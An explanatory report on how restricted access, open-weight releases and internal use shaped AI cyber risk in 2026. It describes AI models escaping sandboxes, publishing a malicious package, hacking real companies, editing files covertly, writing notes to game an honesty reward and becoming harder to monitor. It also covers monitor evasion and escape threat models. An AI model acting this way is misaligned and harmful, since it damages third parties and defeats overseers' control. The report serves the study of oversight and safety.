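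Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature, even when evaluators are independent. Accountants have agreed rules for checking a company's books, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Cotra thinks the evidence should therefore be public, so that many people can argue about what it means and develop standards from it.

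When people took METR for an auditor some years ago, it replied in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its access has grown a great deal since then, and AP (2026) called it "an independent monitoring group" when reporting on its work at Anthropic. For now, though, METR gives an informed opinion, and Anthropic decides how much of the evidence anyone else can see.

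## LLaMA, Kimi and the head start: how long restricted access holds a capability back

A developer can lose control of a restricted capability without deciding to release it, if someone copies the weights or another developer builds and publishes an equally capable model. In 2023, copies of Meta's language model LLaMA spread across the internet about a week after Meta began giving the weights to approved researchers.

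### How LLaMA's weights got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It offered no hosted version. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta sent the files to those it approved, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a copy, which people downloaded through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes parts of it on. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this did not remove the copies already on people's own computers.

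Anyone with the files could also change the model. On 13 March Stanford researchers presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had trained to follow instructions. The training cost less than $600.

A leak is as permanent as publishing the weights. People can run a copy without contacting the developer's servers, so Meta could not shut off access to the leaked LLaMA. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 because the model was hosted.

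LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and its leak led to no known disaster. Meta published the next version in July 2023 for commercial use as well. But the leak showed a basic weakness in giving the weights to vetted people, since one careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The companies with the strongest models now mostly keep the weights private, so a restriction is more likely to lose its effect because a rival catches up. Researchers measure how far behind rivals are by finding how long ago a closed model was as good as the best open-weight model.

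*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale of general ability. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was at the level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

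The research group Epoch AI has a similar index of general ability, and found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. Its cybersecurity version combines models' results on several security tests. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used this version to assess GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the 6-7 month figure. GLM-5.3 had 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while Mythos Preview had 165. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

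Raschka's figure is smaller partly because it covers all kinds of work, and open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. Raschka also had a newer model to measure, since Lee and Barry published their result on 16 October, a week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unlike Lee and Barry, Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. This excludes Mythos Preview, so the gap doesn't include the nine weeks when only Anthropic's partners had it, which are the most important weeks for estimating a head start.

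The measured gap also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, deliberately or not, so public scores probably make open-weight models look somewhat closer than they are.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3. The model did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. It was up to seven months behind on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

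### Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview at hacking

Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was clearly weaker than the American ones. British and American government testers examined its cyberattack ability in July. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, while the leading US models reached step 28.5.

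K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3 but went through much more of the later training. It solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of writing exploits, up from 33.3% for K3, but Anthropic did not use that test for Mythos Preview. The Epoch AI scores from October don't include K3.1 Pro.

The best evidence came on 8 December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges and called Kimi the first open-weight model to reach this level. The older ranges had no active defenders or defensive software. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the new ones include real-time antivirus, signed network traffic and patched machines, and Kimi worked around these defences in some runs. Kimi completed one range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference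 that could easily be chance. Neither model finished the hardest range. Kimi did not refuse any requests, so the testers did not need a jailbreak.

Anthropic had told its partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. If that is right, Kimi K3.1 Pro probably matches Mythos Preview at breaking into networks. It may still be worse at finding unknown flaws in well-tested software and writing exploits for them, the skill that prompted Project Glasswing.

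A high score on one test can be misleading. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83%. But GLM-5.3 was still five points behind on the broader Epoch AI index. GLM-5.3 also scored higher than Fable 5, but Fable 5's filters probably lowered its score.

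### The head start, counted from 7 April

Anthropic's first partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The table shows the number of days from then to several dates when their head start might have ended.

| Possible end of the head start | Date | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 9 June | 63 |
| Lower end of the six-to-seven-month cybersecurity gap | 7 October | 183 |
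| Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 4 November | 211 |
| Upper end of the cybersecurity gap | 7 November | 214 |

The first date is too early for most attackers, because they would also have needed to get past Fable 5's filters. 4 November is a better date if Kimi matches Mythos Preview, and makes the head start about 30 weeks. If Kimi is weaker at finding new flaws, the most important part of the head start had still not ended in December.

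Kimi's weights came out within the range that Epoch AI's gap implies, which mildly supports the method, though the match could be luck. Lee and Barry measured how far GLM-5.3 was behind the models of March and April, and applying their figure to Mythos Preview assumes that the gap stays the same after an unusually large jump in capability. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its own measurements whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. Kimi's release also fits Amodei's estimate in May that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind, though it came at the early end of that range.

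Many defenders had less time. The organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had only a week before Fable 5 came out, and 155 days before Moonshot published the weights.

### What has to be patched before the head start ends

A head start prevents an attack only if the victim's computer is patched before the attacker finds the flaw. The urgent flaws are those that an equally capable model would find quickly, in software that attackers can reach over the internet. Equipment that nobody can update, such as some industrial machinery, has to be protected in other ways, for example by disconnecting it from outside networks.

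Even a smooth repair uses up much of the head start. Writing a patch takes two weeks on average and installing it usually takes another 45 days, for a total of 59 days. For a patch to be installed by 4 November, maintainers had to learn of the flaw by about 6 September. For it to be installed by the release of Fable 5, they had to learn of the flaw by 11 April, four days after the programme began. The real deadlines were earlier, because the two-week average leaves out the many flaws that nobody has patched.

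Publishing a fix can also help attackers, as Anthropic's red team had found with Mythos Preview. Firefox's developers add fixes to its public source code before the new version reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes and got working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the number of Firefox users at more than 200 million. They describe the experiment as a controlled test, so it does not show that criminals have done the same.

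Anyone who can pay for the computing can use GLM-5.3 to turn patches into attacks, and no developer can revoke their access. Fixes for open-source software now need to reach users within hours or days of being published, however long the original head start was.

### Removing hacking material from the training data

Moonshot tried to make its model less dangerous without limiting who could use it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got better at finding and exploiting flaws as its later training grew. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, it removed the security material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

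Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a system for running web applications. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. A version trained on all the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7% in Moonshot's tests.

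The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from about one in ten to one in five, but the model could still do most of what worries people. General programming skill apparently carries over to hacking, as it did with Mythos Preview. A larger cut might remove more of the hacking ability, but would presumably also make the model worse at programming and less useful to defenders.

Unlike an access list, this approach still works after someone downloads the model. Retraining a model to stop refusing is easy because it already has the skill, but teaching it a skill it never fully learned takes suitable data and computing power. Security material is plentiful, though, so a well-funded group could probably recover much of the missing 9.5 points.

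According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid advancing the hacking abilities available anywhere, and said that Kimi remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot did not promise to make the model harmless. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Under the three-month rule, the safety of an open release depends on closed developers, because each time one of them releases a stronger model to the public, the hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable rises three months later, whether or not defenders have finished their repairs.

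Z.ai used both methods in turn. Axios reported that in August the company gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, and the model later became open-weight. A developer that intends to publish its weights can therefore still give defenders some warning, but it loses control over access once it publishes them.

### What attackers were using in autumn 2026

In June 2026, restricting Mythos still kept a capability from attackers. Uren (2026) argued that month, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had advanced so far that the dispute over restricting Mythos no longer mattered, but this was premature. The strongest open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and Opus 4.6 had almost never managed the Firefox exploits that Mythos Preview wrote in most of its attempts. By December,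 Uren's argument was much stronger, at least for breaking into networks.

Attackers were already using weaker models than that. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported findings that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published on 24 November. The centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and the centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

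K3.1 Pro can't have started the rise, which began before Moonshot published the model's weights. The attraction is more likely to be price than strength. When AISI ran its network attacks in the summer, a long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker looking for any badly protected company can afford to try it on hundreds.

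K3.1 Pro may be less attractive to small criminals because it is so expensive to run. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which already needs roughly $200,000 worth of chips. Most users will have to rent it from a hosting company, which could in principle watch for attacks, but a state or a rich criminal group can run it privately.

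Glasswing used its head start to look for flaws that nobody knew about. If the centre's account is representative, most organisations faced a different danger that autumn, because attackers mostly succeeded against those that had neglected ordinary precautions. Restricting the newest model cannot protect these organisations from models that people have already downloaded. It can still help against the illegally resold accounts, which the developer can close once it notices them.

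## Internal use and testing while public access is limited

A developer's own staff can use a model even when outside access is limited to approved customers. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its employees on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced that the public would not get the model. They used it heavily for coding, generating data, research and security work, often as an agent that worked for hours with little supervision. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report it published with the announcement, is almost entirely about this internal use. Anthropic left the dangers of outside use out of the assessment because so few outsiders had the model.

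### The 24-hour check before internal use

Anthropic had let its staff use earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. Mythos Preview seemed so capable that the company first held a 24-hour review, in case the model damaged the company's internal systems. During the review, only a small group could use the model. Specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers, put the model through simulated scenarios, and pressed it to steal its own weights, but it refused. They found no sign of consistent hidden goals, and research leaders approved internal use.

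The review missed the worst behaviour, as Anthropic acknowledged. This appeared in long working sessions on networked computers, which the automated tests could not imitate well, and it was too rare for a small group to be likely to meet it in a day. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model:

- In a test, a simulated user told the model to get out of a sealed computer and send the researcher a message. It did so, and then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked for.
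- A researcher asked it to end one job on a server. It shut down every similar job, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful.
- While preparing some code for an employee, it published the code on a public web page.
- It found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, and then kept its changes out of the files' history.

Anthropic changed the training in response and saw nothing as severe from the final version. It admitted that when it first let staff use the early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed. Internal use was therefore the most informative test of the model, but the company ran it on its own working systems.

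### Six ways the model could do lasting damage

The risk report considers six routes to serious harm:

1. Doing deliberately poor work on safety research, spread over many tasks
2. Sabotaging a few important safety experiments
3. Planting weaknesses in Anthropic's code for later models to use
4. Corrupting the training data of later models
5. Copying weights to an outside computer and running there
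6. Running an unmonitored copy of itself inside Anthropic

Restricting customers does nothing about any of these, and most of them would do their harm through later models.

Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it considered the model its best-aligned so far. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous climbs. Staff gave Mythos Preview harder work and more freedom than they gave earlier models, so its rare mistakes could do more damage.

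The verdict rests mainly on the lack of evidence that the model would try any of this. Anthropic was less confident that it would catch an attempt, and rated its monitoring a weak safeguard on four of the six routes and a moderate one on the other two. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, read much of what Mythos Preview wrote and did, and researchers then examined about 50 suspicious sessions a week. The best attack that METR's tester devised got past this system almost every time. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find the same gaps because nobody had told it about them. The monitoring also reviews activity after it happens, so it is better suited to damage that staff can undo, such as sabotaged code, than to stolen weights.

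Anthropic also found that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to the software that scored its answers in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. This can teach a model to hide reasoning that monitors need to read, and Anthropic did not know how much it had affected the model. In a separate exercise, the company's alignment audit failed to detect a model that researchers had trained to put bugs in code, though the monitoring caught it. Anthropic concluded that its standard of rigour was sufficient for Mythos Preview but would not be for much more capable models. That seems fair, but the company was already using Mythos Preview to help build those models.

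### The weights as a target

A restricted model may be a more attractive target for thieves than a public one, because they cannot get access by buying a subscription. Anthropic designed its security to stop most criminals and corporate spies. It did not claim it could stop the most capable states, or insiders who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, and limits on network traffic slow any attempt to copy files of several terabytes.

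Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, partly because Mythos was valuable enough to interest well-funded attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, around the time Fable 5 came out. The months of restricted access therefore gave Anthropic time to protect the model from theft, though the company had already been using the model for more than a month when the effort began.

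### How much internal use speeds up research

A model that helps its developer build the next one can shorten the time everyone else has to prepare. For this reason, later proposals would have a developer wait before using a much stronger model to build its successor.

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to reach and test these insights. Anthropic's combined score for its models' abilities had begun rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date used to separate the earlier period from the later one.

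Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model was less than doubling its pace of progress. It gave several reasons:

- The faster rise came before Mythos Preview could have helped, and interviews with the researchers traced it to human ideas developed without much help from earlier models.
- Good ideas still need large experiments, so research also depends on computing power.
- When the company investigated early reports of major discoveries by the model, the contributions proved real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind.
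- Only one of 18 employees surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher.

The model could also waste effort in ways a good researcher would not. After one job to speed up some code, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

Anthropic did not publish the figure that links a fourfold gain in productivity to a less than twofold gain in progress. It said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it saw, or about 40 times normal productivity. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19 (log 2 divided by log 40), and a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast. With a power of 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the rate of progress. The fourfold figure is an average of people's impressions of their own work.

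Even at 1.3 times the normal pace, Anthropic would have gained about four and a half extra weeks of progress in the fifteen weeks between the start of internal use and the release of Fable 5. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October, which suggests a larger effect from later models, but the low end of its range was 1.3 times.

### Tests that reached real systems

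On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations, which it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) cited both companies' disclosures as evidence that laboratories might not be securing their tests well enough. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic revealed a fourth case of its own on 9 September that its first search had missed.

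| Model under test | Disclosed in 2026 | How it reached the internet | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 21 July | Exploited an unknown flaw in a sealed environment | Entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 July | Connection left open by mistake | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 30 July | Connection left open by mistake | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed |
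| Internal Anthropic research model | 30 July | Connection left open by mistake | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| Claude Mythos 5, in British tests | 4 August | Testers deliberately gave it access | Took a series of unauthorised actions |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 September | Connection left open by mistake | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

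Anthropic's four cases came from exercises built by the security laboratory Irregular. The model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions incorrectly said that it had no internet access and did not say which systems were off limits.

Mythos 5 made the most extensive effort. It found fictional instructions telling employees to install a package that did not exist, and set out to publish a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found a free email service that worked. The package was online for about an hour. One system that installed it belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. Early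 in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but it then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that everything was simulated.

Restricting customer access could not have prevented these cases, because no outside customer was using the models. One was a research model built for internal use. The testers had removed the usual filters, so in this respect the tests were less protected than the public product. Anthropic later found that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three cases it reported in July.

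### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. By September, the company thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

To test those beliefs, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same computer output without the earlier context. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that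 they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It found no hidden goals, coordination between models, or attempts at concealment.

In July, Anthropic took it as an encouraging sign that the research model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real. In reruns the model usually continued, so the original result may have been luck. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in about 30%. They always wrote first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test is weaker evidence of how they would treat real systems.

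Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed, because some of these tasks reward a model for cheating. It trained one model on 80 such tasks, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can cause this behaviour, but Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

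The incidents also exposed a gap in the monitoring described in the April risk report, which had not covered most tests. Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, along with some training, and built a system that blocks an attempt to escape before the model can carry it out. It extended its monitoring to most internal use of its strongest models. Outside testers now have to agree to several rules:

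- Keep tests off the internet unless a test needs access, and check the isolation before starting
- Make sure that the task can be solved
- Tell the model what it may and may not touch, as instructions and not as claims about its surroundings
- Monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes out of bounds

These rules are sensible, and most would have helped in the four cases. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because it also accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases independently, with access to records and staff. Anthropic also widened its own search to about 481 million records and reported finding nothing else as severe.

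### Whether Anthropic owed the public a risk discussion

Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview's risks on 7 April. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably required the company to publish it sooner.

When Anthropic decides to "publicly deploy" a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, version 3.0 of the policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the model changes that report. Anthropic must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

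The charge under the first rule is that Anthropic gave partners the model too early. Anthropic's April announcement said that many had already been using it for several weeks, so their head start was longer than a count from 7 April suggests. The post argues that any use outside Anthropic should count as public deployment, in which case the discussion was several weeks late.

One commenter, who does not work for Anthropic, replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary people can use a model, and they could not use Mythos Preview. On that reading, the first rule did not apply, and Anthropic published more than the rule required. Others pointed out that Anthropic's system card cites this rule when explaining its decisions about Mythos Preview, which suggests that the company thought it applied. The commenter thought the passage might be left over from an earlier document or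 an earlier plan for a public release. Anthropic did not reply in the discussion.

The system card makes the author's reading somewhat more convincing. If giving the model to about 50 organisations in April was a public deployment, then giving it to some of them in March seems to have been one too.

The second charge is weaker. The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significant additional risk, and the policy sets no time limit for making that decision. If Anthropic decided on the first day of internal use, the discussion was due in late March. If it decided after about 8 March, or never decided, it did not miss the deadline. A risk described as "very low, but higher" could also fall short of "significant". The author consulted Claude Opus 4.6, which answered that Anthropic had probably broken this rule too, but the author thought the model overstated its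 case.

The author doubted that the delay mattered much for the largest risks, but saw it as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklists. The delay matters more for staged access in general, because if "public" means open to everyone, a developer could give a model to hundreds of companies for months before this rule required it to publish anything about the risks. The author proposed defining public deployment as any deployment outside the company. That would close the gap, but the developer would still publish its discussion of the risks after its own staff had started using the model.

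## Training halts and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, August to November 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of the training and internal use that staged access does not restrict. Each halt covered only part of one company's development, and both companies kept selling models throughout.

| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, from November |
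|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run, and Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Riskier reinforcement learning and cybersecurity tests on unreleased models | Pretraining of the next model |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and work that met the new rules | Other training, and the launch of Fable 5.1 | Work on models already trained |
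| How long | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Several weeks for most of the training | At least six weeks |
| What would end it | New security and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment | A working real-time monitor, and manual review of some tasks | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress |
| Who could check | OpenAI named nobody | Anthropic named nobody | Evaluators inside the company, if they look |

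### OpenAI's halt

The first of OpenAI's two reasons to stop work was the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its strongest models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that played a key part in the break-in.

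The second reason was Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking abilities. A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

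OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI therefore had less discretion than Anthropic did in April, when no policy required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. But OpenAI still decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the new safeguards were enough, and by mid-August it was also rewriting the framework.

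On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to better-isolated systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

Meanwhile, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described an automatic pause if they cannot, but according to OpenAI the staff are "expected to pause the activity", so this safeguard still depends on people acting in time.

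OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It had described the security measures in some detail and said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, but it had not said how much, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

### Astra's release

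OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the company suspected some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's V8. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and used two zero-days it had found along the way. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

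Between the first warning and the release, OpenAI worked to prevent both misuse of Astra and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. On jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

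The second result, an absence of observed failures, does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI said so in a note it added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after the release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra was also harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI thought the model still struggled to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, but called the decline in monitorability serious. The company had improved the model's behaviour and widened its monitoring, but it released Astra without solving this problem.

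OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme on 3 September, 27 days after the initial announcement. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quoted OpenAI's plan to offer the model to paying ChatGPT users and through the API "over the coming days". Founderz's *ChatGPT-6 and GPT-6 Astra* described a phased release to these users.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout to the restricted release of Mythos, because businesses could use Astra to deal with vulnerabilities before others got access. This overstates the similarity, since Mythos Preview's partners had a nine-week head start, while Astra's first users had days, less than the average time to patch a serious flaw. Everyone else's protection came mainly from the limit on Astra's functions. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small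 group of testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue, but had not fully done so by late November.

### Anthropic's halt after the July incidents

On 14 August Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models did not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards described in the report. OpenAI disclosed a training halt on 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* presented the two companies as publicly diverging. On 31 August Anthropic revealed that it had also stopped some training.

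After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and earns rewards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests.

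The halt was probably still in force when Anthropic published its report on 14 August. The two are compatible because the report was about whether the models' abilities called for a pause, while the halt was about unsafe training and testing conditions. But someone reading the report in mid-August could not have known that some training had stopped.

Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. To restart it, Anthropic adapted the new monitor that detects escape attempts so that training would not reward the model for evading the monitor. Some environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others until an improved monitor was ready. This is a sensible way to end a halt, because low-risk tasks don't have to wait for high-risk ones. Customers would hardly have noticed the halt, because Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September.

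Anthropic had also set "strict exit criteria" that each reassigned team had to meet before returning to its usual work, but did not publish them. The criteria applied to the security effort that began in April, which also took some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The July incidents were not the reason for the reassignments, although Axios covered the criteria alongside the halt, and most teams had already met them.

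The same post described two earlier interruptions. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code and adding large numbers of disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, the month it announced Project Glasswing, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and returned those to use only after fixing them. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so a few faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

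Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's halts were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that were predictable and verifiable across all the leading developers, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Anthropic largely agreed about coordination. It distinguished its own internal decisions from an industry-wide mechanism, which it said the world would benefit from having as soon as possible.

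### What Anthropic delayed in November

The pseudonymous commentator Roon had responded to the summer's halts by asking companies to act before anything went wrong next time. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced a delay that he said was not a reaction to any incident, and described three separate measures.

| What waited | Reason given | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | To improve the security of its weights and its alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
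| General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Until the filters improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No length given |

Anthropic had delayed training, paused releases and placed limits on its own staff. The six-week delay applies only to pretraining, the long first phase of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that training the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time.

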